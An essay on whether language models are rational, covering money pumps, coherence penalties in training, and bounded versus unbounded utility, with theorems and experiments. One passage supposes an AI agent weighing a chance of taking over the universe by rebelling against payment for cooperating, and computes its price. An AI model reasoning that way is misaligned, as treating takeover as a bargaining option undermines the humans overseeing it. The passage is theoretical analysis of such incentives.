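*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues on theoretical grounds that any system that works by predicting the next word must have incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences, and so be open to Dutch books and money pumps. Even if this is right, the guaranteed loss could be tiny. When GPT-OSS-120B was given all the questions in one prompt, its remaining incoherence was about as large as rounding alone would produce.

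### The proposal in *Revealed Rationality*

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposed using measures like this one to train models, but didn't train any. The method has three steps:

1. Generate a set of artificial choice problems.
2. Record the model's choices.
3. Calculate how far the choices are from fitting any coherent set of beliefs or preferences, and use the result as a score or as a penalty in training.

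Nobody has to decide which choices are correct, because the penalty depends only on how the model's choices fit together. Andrews describes three versions:

| What the model does | When the penalty is zero |
|---|---|
| States the probabilities of related events | Some probability distribution fits all its answers |
| Divides a budget between goods at various prices | Some utility function fits all its purchases |
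| Divides a budget between assets that pay out in different circumstances | Some probability distribution and some utility function together fit all its purchases |

The first penalty is the guaranteed Dutch-book profit. For an example of the second, suppose a model has $10 to spend on fruit each week. In the first week, apples cost $1 and oranges cost $2, and it buys two apples and four oranges. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and it buys four apples and two oranges. Each week it could have bought the other week's basket for $8, so its choices imply that it prefers each basket to the other. It could have bought the same fruit over the two weeks for $16 instead of $20.

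The penalty is the fraction by which the budget used in these comparisons must shrink for the contradiction to disappear. When the budget is $8 instead of $10, neither basket costs less than the budget, so the choices no longer contradict each other. The score is therefore 8/10 = 0.8, and the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

Andrews cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 on this score. The experiment involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so the model had few chances to contradict itself. The third version is stricter, since a model might have coherent probabilities and preferences and still not use the probabilities when it chooses. Andrews found no published test of the third version on language models.

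### Has anyone run a money pump on a language model?

Andrews cites a 2025 paper, *Dutch books and money pumps*, in which Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper constructed both kinds of deal to exploit language models' inconsistencies. They also proposed correcting the models' outputs afterwards to remove the weakness. But *Revealed Rationality* doesn't report how much the deals extracted, how many trades they took or whether the models knew about the later offers. Without those details, we can't tell whether these were money pumps in the strict sense or closer to the dean's original scheme.

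The other studies of preferences collected separate choices, which can show that a pump might succeed. A strict test would find a circle in a model's choices, then announce all the offers in the Upfront Money Pump and see whether the model paid. I expect many reasoning models would refuse, because the whole deal fits into a short prompt and paying for something one already has is an obvious mistake. GPT-OSS-120B became less incoherent when it saw all the questions together, which gives some support to this expectation, although that test concerned probabilities. A model that refused might still make circular choices when it saw the options separately.

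Conversely, an agent can answer every question consistently today and still be open to a pump that takes time. *Utility Engineering* found that GPT-4o discounted future money hyperbolically, meaning that a one-month delay matters much more when it starts now than when it starts a year from now. Larger models fitted this pattern better. Suppose an agent values a dollar in t months at 1/(1 + 0.1t) of a dollar today, and applies the same rule again at every later date. It is due to receive $1,080 in 13 months. In month 12, someone will offer it $1,000 immediately instead.

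Today it values the $1,080 at about $470 and the $1,000 at about $455, so it would rather wait. In month 12 it will value the $1,080 at $982, so it will take the $1,000. If it foresees this, it will pay $10 today to prevent the offer, although it could keep the $1,080 for free by refusing the $1,000 in month 12. Its choices are transitive at each date, so a test on a single day wouldn't reveal the problem. The researchers asked GPT-4o only to choose between money now and money later, and didn't check whether its preference would reverse as the date approached.

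### Did exploitation make models more coherent?

Several of these studies found some models more coherent than others, but this doesn't show that losses to exploiters caused the difference. In *Incoherent Values?*, the same models became more coherent when the researchers switched reasoning on, without further training. *Utility Engineering* compared existing models of different sizes, which also differ in many other ways.

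Training can also make a model more coherent even when that isn't the goal. Andrews describes work by Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model for accurate forecasts and found that its forecasts also became harder to exploit. To see why we might expect this, suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain, and training penalises the squared error of each forecast. Whether or not it rains, the total penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If the model had said 50% for each, the penalty would have been 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. Scoring forecasts this way therefore pushes the model towards coherence even if nobody bets against it.

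Other training seems to have had the opposite effect. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The models generally satisfied Transitivity, and violations occurred only in versions with extra training for conversation or following instructions.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that penalising exploitability can increase coherence. Dragonevskiy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 using a program that calculated the best two-bet Dutch book against the model's probabilities, then penalised the model by the resulting profit. For example, such a book can exploit a model whose probabilities for a statement and its negation don't add up to 1. Across ten training runs, the typical profit was 0.15 cents per dollar staked, compared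 with 28 cents for models trained only to answer factual questions. Accuracy on new facts was about the same, at 85% and 83%.

Some of this improvement came from another part of the training, which scored the model's probabilities against known facts. On its own, that scoring reduced the exploiter's profit from 28 cents to about 12. But it didn't help when the exploiter bet on differences between the model's answers to the same question in two formats. Adding the Dutch-book penalty cut the profit from those bets by about 70%.

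The scoring was still necessary. In half the runs of an earlier experiment without it, the models became coherent in a bad way. Some gave every statement a probability of 50%, which protects them from Dutch books but gives the user no information. Others became extremely confident in answers that were consistent with one another but bore little relation to the truth.

This experiment shows that finite Dutch books can push a model toward coherence when developers build them into training and the model encounters them constantly. It concerns beliefs, not preferences. Because the exploiter was part of the training program, the experiment isn't evidence that models become coherent by losing money to real adversaries.

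### What finitely many choices can't settle

Andrews notes that conditions such as Continuity don't constrain preferences over a finite collection of options, so a finite test can't detect the candy-bar lover. *Sparks of Rationality* nevertheless includes Continuity among its tests, and a finite test can support the axiom in a particular case. If a model prefers a 99% chance of $100 to a certain $50, and a certain $50 to a 1% chance of $100, it satisfies Continuity for $100, $50 and nothing. Buchanan and Foster also report a test of continuity, but they use the word for a different property, which is that a model responds smoothly to gradual changes in return and risk.

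Tests of this kind also can't determine whether a model's utility is bounded. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's utility for money was close to linear, like Lin's. Mazeika and colleagues fitted logarithmic curves to how models valued increasing quantities of a good. Both kinds of function are unbounded if extended to all amounts, but a function that follows either curve up to the largest amount tested and then levels off would fit the same answers equally well. An agent with logarithmic utility for money at all amounts and no other wealth would pay only $4 for the ordinary St Petersburg ticket, but it would pay any finite price for a game with prizes of 2^(2^n) dollars.

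Researchers could describe an infinite gamble to a model in a short prompt and ask about it. The answer would be evidence of how the model reasons, and perhaps of what it would do if it believed such an offer. But models' training data includes a lot about the St Petersburg paradox, so the answer might just repeat a standard solution. To check, researchers could give the model Lin's choice of whether to pay $50 to avoid the stranger, without naming the paradox, and compare its answers for games with and without a limit on the number of tosses.

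## What finite pressure leaves open about an agent's preferences

Suppose training removed every weakness an agent had to finite pumps over the outcomes covered in training. Incomplete preferences and preferences that break Continuity might survive. Even if they don't, and the agent's choices among these outcomes fit some utility function, the pumps don't determine which one, because every expected utility maximiser is safe from them. Ordinary rewards can teach the agent how to handle risk among these outcomes, but they leave open how it values any others.

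### Two utility functions that agree up to a million

Suppose every outcome in training gives the agent between zero and one million units of some good, such as dollars. A linear agent has the utility function u(x) = x for every amount x. A levelling agent has the same function up to one million, but above that its utility is

v(x) = 2,000,000 − 10^12/x.

The two parts of v meet at one million with the same slope, so the curve has no kink there. It keeps rising but never reaches two million.

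| Amount | Utility for the linear agent | Utility for the levelling agent |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 1 million | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 million | 10,000,000 | 1,900,000 |
| 1 billion | 1,000,000,000 | 1,999,000 |

A prospect whose outcomes all lie within the range has the same expected utility for both agents, so they rank all such prospects alike. No pump or test built from those outcomes can tell the agents apart.

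If each agent can choose between one million for certain and a 25% chance of ten million, the linear agent values the gamble at 2.5 million and takes it. The levelling agent values the gamble at 0.25 × 1,900,000 = 475,000 and takes the certain million. It would need a chance of about 53% to prefer the gamble. At 50% or less, it would refuse however large the prize was.

Training with larger prizes only moves the point beyond which the functions can separate. How a trained system values larger amounts depends on how it generalises, which varies with the training method. Zhang and colleagues' model chose the safe option at astronomical stakes about 65% of the time after learning from worked answers, but only about 46% after learning from pairs of better and worse answers. Dhoot and colleagues found that wording mattered too, and that all four of their models chose the cautious option more often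 with statements about the model's character than with rules for particular situations.

How far a trained agent's caution carries over can depend on the kind of good as well as the amount. In the Gemma models that Dhoot and colleagues trained, caution about money carried over strongly to hours of computing time, but more weakly to saving lives and to money for another person.

### When the difference would show

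One view is that it hardly matters whether an agent's utility is bounded, because every seller has a limited budget and every task ends. If an agent is sure that no outcome can exceed some amount L, its linear utility never exceeds L either, so every option has a finite expected utility. Whether its utility would keep rising above L matters only for outcomes it considers impossible.

This is a good answer to worries about infinite gambles, but the two functions also disagree about large finite ones. Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AI includes an agent with utility 1 − e^(−0.000001w) for wealth of w dollars. This agent is roughly indifferent between a certain $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001. A linear agent values that gamble at $1,000.50, so the two agents' valuations differ by only 50 cents. That difference would be hard to detect in a language model, whose choices can depend on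 the order of the options when it is close to indifferent.

Suppose, however, that each agent thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it rebels, and that there is a 51% chance humans will keep their promise to pay it if it cooperates. The risk-averse agent will cooperate for about $3.9 million. The linear agent would want about 98% of the universe's resources, because 0.51 × 0.98 is about 0.5. This is a single choice between two gambles, each with two possible results.

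For a decision like this, where utility levels off matters more than whether it is bounded. An agent whose utility rises in a straight line until it controls the whole universe, and then levels off, has bounded utility but would demand the same 98%.

Finite limits also don't stop an agent from chasing tiny chances. A linear agent that is sure nothing exceeds 10^80 units will still give up a guaranteed million units for a one-in-10^70 chance of 10^80, because that chance has an expected value of ten billion.

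### De Blanc's theorem

The opposing view is that unbounded utility causes trouble even if nobody offers the agent a gamble. If the agent gives some probability to ever larger outcomes, its own uncertainty about the world may amount to a St Petersburg gamble. Peter de Blanc (2007) proved a theorem of this kind in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*.

In his model, the agent faces an unknown rule that turns each whole number into another whole number. It has tried finitely many inputs and knows the results. It must now choose another input, and its utility depends on the output. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

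1. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits the results so far. (A rule is computable if some program can work out its output for every input.)
2. Some program can take the code for any of these rules and calculate a positive number that is no higher than the rule's probability.
3. The agent's utility is unbounded, and its size, ignoring the sign, is always at least that of some unbounded computable function.

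The expected utility of trying a new input k is the sum, over all the rules f that the agent considers possible, of

(probability of f) × U(f(k)).

De Blanc proves that this sum doesn't converge for any untried input, so the agent can't use expected utility to choose between them.

The reason is that a short description can name an enormous number. Suppose utility equals the output, and each extra symbol in a rule's description divides its probability by 100:

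| The rule's output | Probability, compared with the first rule | Output × relative probability |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 9^9 | 1 in 10,000 | About 38,742 |
| 9^9^9 | 1 in 100 million | A number with more than 369 million digits |

The proof uses a function B(x), the largest output that any of the first x programs gives for the given input, ignoring programs that never finish. B exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. For each program that sets a record, de Blanc constructs a rule that agrees with all the known results but gives an output whose utility is at least as large as the record. The second assumption prevents the probabilities of these rules from shrinking faster than a computable rate, and B outgrows that rate infinitely often. Infinitely many terms in the sum are therefore at least 1 in size, so the sum can't converge.

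If the utility function is bounded, the sum always converges. So for computable utility functions, under de Blanc's assumptions about probability, expected utilities converge exactly when utility is bounded.

More experience, such as a longer training run, wouldn't solve the problem. In a later paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) considered an agent that acts and observes repeatedly and whose utility depends on everything it will ever observe. If its utility is computable and has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If it has no lower limit either, the expected utility is always undefined. Any finite history fits infinitely many environments, including ones that will later produce enormous utilities. Observations can't make an environment less probable if it was certain to produce them.

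### Objections to the theorem

De Blanc's assumptions fit AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and has unlimited computing power. A real system has finite memory and can't keep a separate probability for each of infinitely many rules. De Blanc lists using a smaller set of hypotheses as one way to avoid the problem.

However, an agent can get an infinite expectation from much simpler beliefs. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) discusses probability distributions whose average is infinite. For example, suppose the chance that a loss exceeds x dollars is 1/x, for every x above 1. Losses between $1 and $10 then add about $2.30 to the expected loss, losses between $10 and $100 add another $2.30, and so on without end. A program can store this distribution in one line. An agent that fitted it to past losses and valued every dollar equally would face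 an infinite expected loss, unless it knew of a limit on how much it could lose.

The second assumption is also open to question. An agent could make its sums converge by dividing each rule's probability by the size of the utility that rule predicts. No program could then calculate the required lower bound, because no program can calculate how quickly those utilities grow. But the agent's beliefs would then depend on its values, so two agents with the same evidence would disagree about the size of the universe if one cared more about large universes.

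Such a penalty seems more reasonable for claims about the agent's own influence, since few agents can decide the fate of an enormous population. Christiano replies that if such a population is possible, it could also consist of people in ordinary situations making similar decisions. The stakes of an ordinary decision, summed over all these people, could then be just as large.

De Blanc's 2009 model also assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, as if a person cared about their perception of their family instead of about their family. He describes this as possibly his most philosophically questionable assumption. His proof doesn't cover an agent that cares about the world itself, and whether such an agent's expected utilities converge depends on its utility function. The proof also doesn't cover every uncomputable utility function. For example, if utility equals the length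 of the shortest program that could generate the agent's perceptions, it is unbounded, but every policy has a finite expected utility.

A more basic objection is that the four axioms don't determine how to rank infinite prospects. The theorem therefore shows only that expected utility can't rank the options of an agent with unbounded utility, not that the agent has no preferences between them. The agent would need another rule for infinite prospects, and Christiano's impossibility result limits what that rule can be like.

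Bounded utility doesn't guarantee that the agent can decide, either. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI to more general utility functions, describes an agent that should take a certain action eventually but always does better by waiting one more step. Suppose, for instance, that acting at step n is worth 1 − 1/n and never acting is worth nothing. Every policy then has an expected utility between 0 and 1, but no policy is best. To guarantee a best policy, the paper requires utility to be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make very little difference. (This is separate from the Continuity axiom.)

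### Christiano's practical reason

Christiano says he first turned against unbounded utility because of questions he was trying to answer, not because of impossibility results. He wanted to know, for example, how valuable it is to speed up technological progress, or how bad it would be if a misaligned AI took over the world. When he assumed that utility grows in proportion to the number of people, he couldn't get coherent answers, and he found no sensible adjustment that would produce them.

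An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose someone wants to know whether faster progress is good, and thinks the answer depends on how large the future population could be:

| Possible population | Probability | Probability × population | Effect of faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | Nearly 1 | About 10^10 | Good |
| 10^50 | 10^−20 | 10^30 | Bad |
| 10^100 | 10^−40 | 10^60 | Good |
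| 10^200 | 10^−60 | 10^140 | Bad |

If utility is proportional to population and the effects are proportional too, the last row always determines the answer. Faster progress comes out as good with three rows but bad with four. If utility instead levels off at twice the value of 10^10 people, the first row determines the answer and adding more rows makes almost no difference.

This table is finite, so the problem doesn't depend on an infinite sum. A very high ceiling on utility is also little help, because utility that levels off at 10^100 people still lets the third row outweigh the first two. Christiano is more optimistic about large but bounded utilities, which he thinks would usually favor familiar actions, such as keeping options open and finding out more before acting.

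### Would selection for competence remove the trait?

An agent that reasoned like this would make a poor assistant. If asked to book a flight, it might keep looking for more and more remote possibilities without deciding, or change its mind each time it thought of another. Its developers would want to correct this even if nobody tried to exploit it.

This pressure is in one respect stronger than pressure from money pumps. A pump lowers an agent's reward only in episodes where someone offers the pump, whereas an agent that can't reach a decision fails at ordinary tasks. This failure would occur constantly during training, and training could correct it as long as the agent sometimes succeeded.

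But the fault is of a different kind. An agent that pays for what it could have kept for free does badly by its own preferences. A linear agent that ignores the flight to pursue a one-in-10^70 chance of something enormous may be doing exactly what its preferences recommend, and it is the user who goes without a ticket. Training that stops this behaviour doesn't have to make the agent more coherent. It only has to get the flight booked, and there are at least three ways to do that:

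- The agent could have bounded utility, like the levelling agent.
- It could keep its linear utility but treat any chance below one in a billion as zero.
- It could keep its linear utility but have a limited model of the world, in which nothing is worth more than, say, 100 million units.

All three agents would behave alike in tasks with ordinary stakes and ordinary odds. They come apart when someone offers them larger prizes:

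| Offer | Levelling agent | Agent that ignores tiny chances | Agent with a limited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million for certain, or a 25% chance of 10 million | Certain amount | Gamble | Gamble |
| 1 million for certain, or a 1-in-1,000 chance of 10^20 | Certain amount | Gamble | Certain amount, until it learns that the prize is possible |
| 1,000 for certain, or a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10^20 | Certain amount | Certain amount | Certain amount, until it learns that the prize is possible |

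The risk of exploitation does count against ignoring tiny chances. An agent with this habit prefers a 1.5-in-a-billion chance of a trillion units, which it values at 1,500, to 1,000 units for certain. If it must first win a coin toss to get either option, the chance of the trillion falls to 0.75 in a billion. The agent treats that chance as zero, so it prefers the toss for 1,000 units. The finite pump for Independence exploits this kind of reversal. Ignoring tiny chances could therefore make an agent more competent at ordinary tasks while opening it to a finite pump, although an exploiter would have to offer it a gamble with very long odds.

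A limited model of the world seems the easiest of the three for training to produce. Ordinary tasks rarely reward a system for thinking about astronomically large outcomes, and thinking about them takes time. But the system's utility is still linear, so if it later learns that much larger outcomes are possible, it will value them linearly too, and this protection could disappear. Bounded utility would still protect the system after it learned more, but selection on ordinary tasks doesn't reward that.

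Limited resources can also make an agent look as if it has bounded utility. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies agents that have to stop once they run out of resources, and finds that this changes their attitudes to risk. Suppose a linear agent can pay one unit for a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning ten million. The ticket is worth ten units on average, for an expected gain of nine. But if spending its last unit would force the agent to stop and forfeit future earnings worth more than nine units, it should keep that unit. Its caution comes from its budget and would disappear if it became rich. The paper also considers conditions that make agents more willing to take risks, so this pressure doesn't always lead to caution.

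Existing models give some evidence about which of these traits training has produced. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 language models how much they would pay to play the St Petersburg game. With moderate randomness in their answers, 26 models gave a finite price, and the median was $10. With no randomness, 25 did, and the median was $20.

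When the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, at least 25 of the 28 models bid exactly the expected payoff of $21, as the linear agent would. A low price for the unlimited game therefore may not indicate bounded utility.

A model that bids $10 for the full game and $21 for the limited one puts a higher price on the worse game. Neither utility function explains both bids. The linear agent would pay any price for the full game. If the units are dollars, the levelling agent would pay about $21.60 for it, slightly more than for the limited version. If these bids reflected stable preferences, a model that owned a ticket for the full game would pay up to $11 to exchange it for a ticket for the limited game, which never pays more and sometimes pays less.

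Huang and colleagues suggest that models may have learned what a reasonable answer to this sort of question looks like. That would explain the low bids even if the models have neither bounded utility nor any rule about tiny chances. A few models didn't name a finite price, which is evidence that selection for competence need not remove every sign of unbounded utility. A model can offer to pay an infinite price for an imaginary ticket and still be good at ordinary tasks, as long as it doesn't reason that way while doing them.
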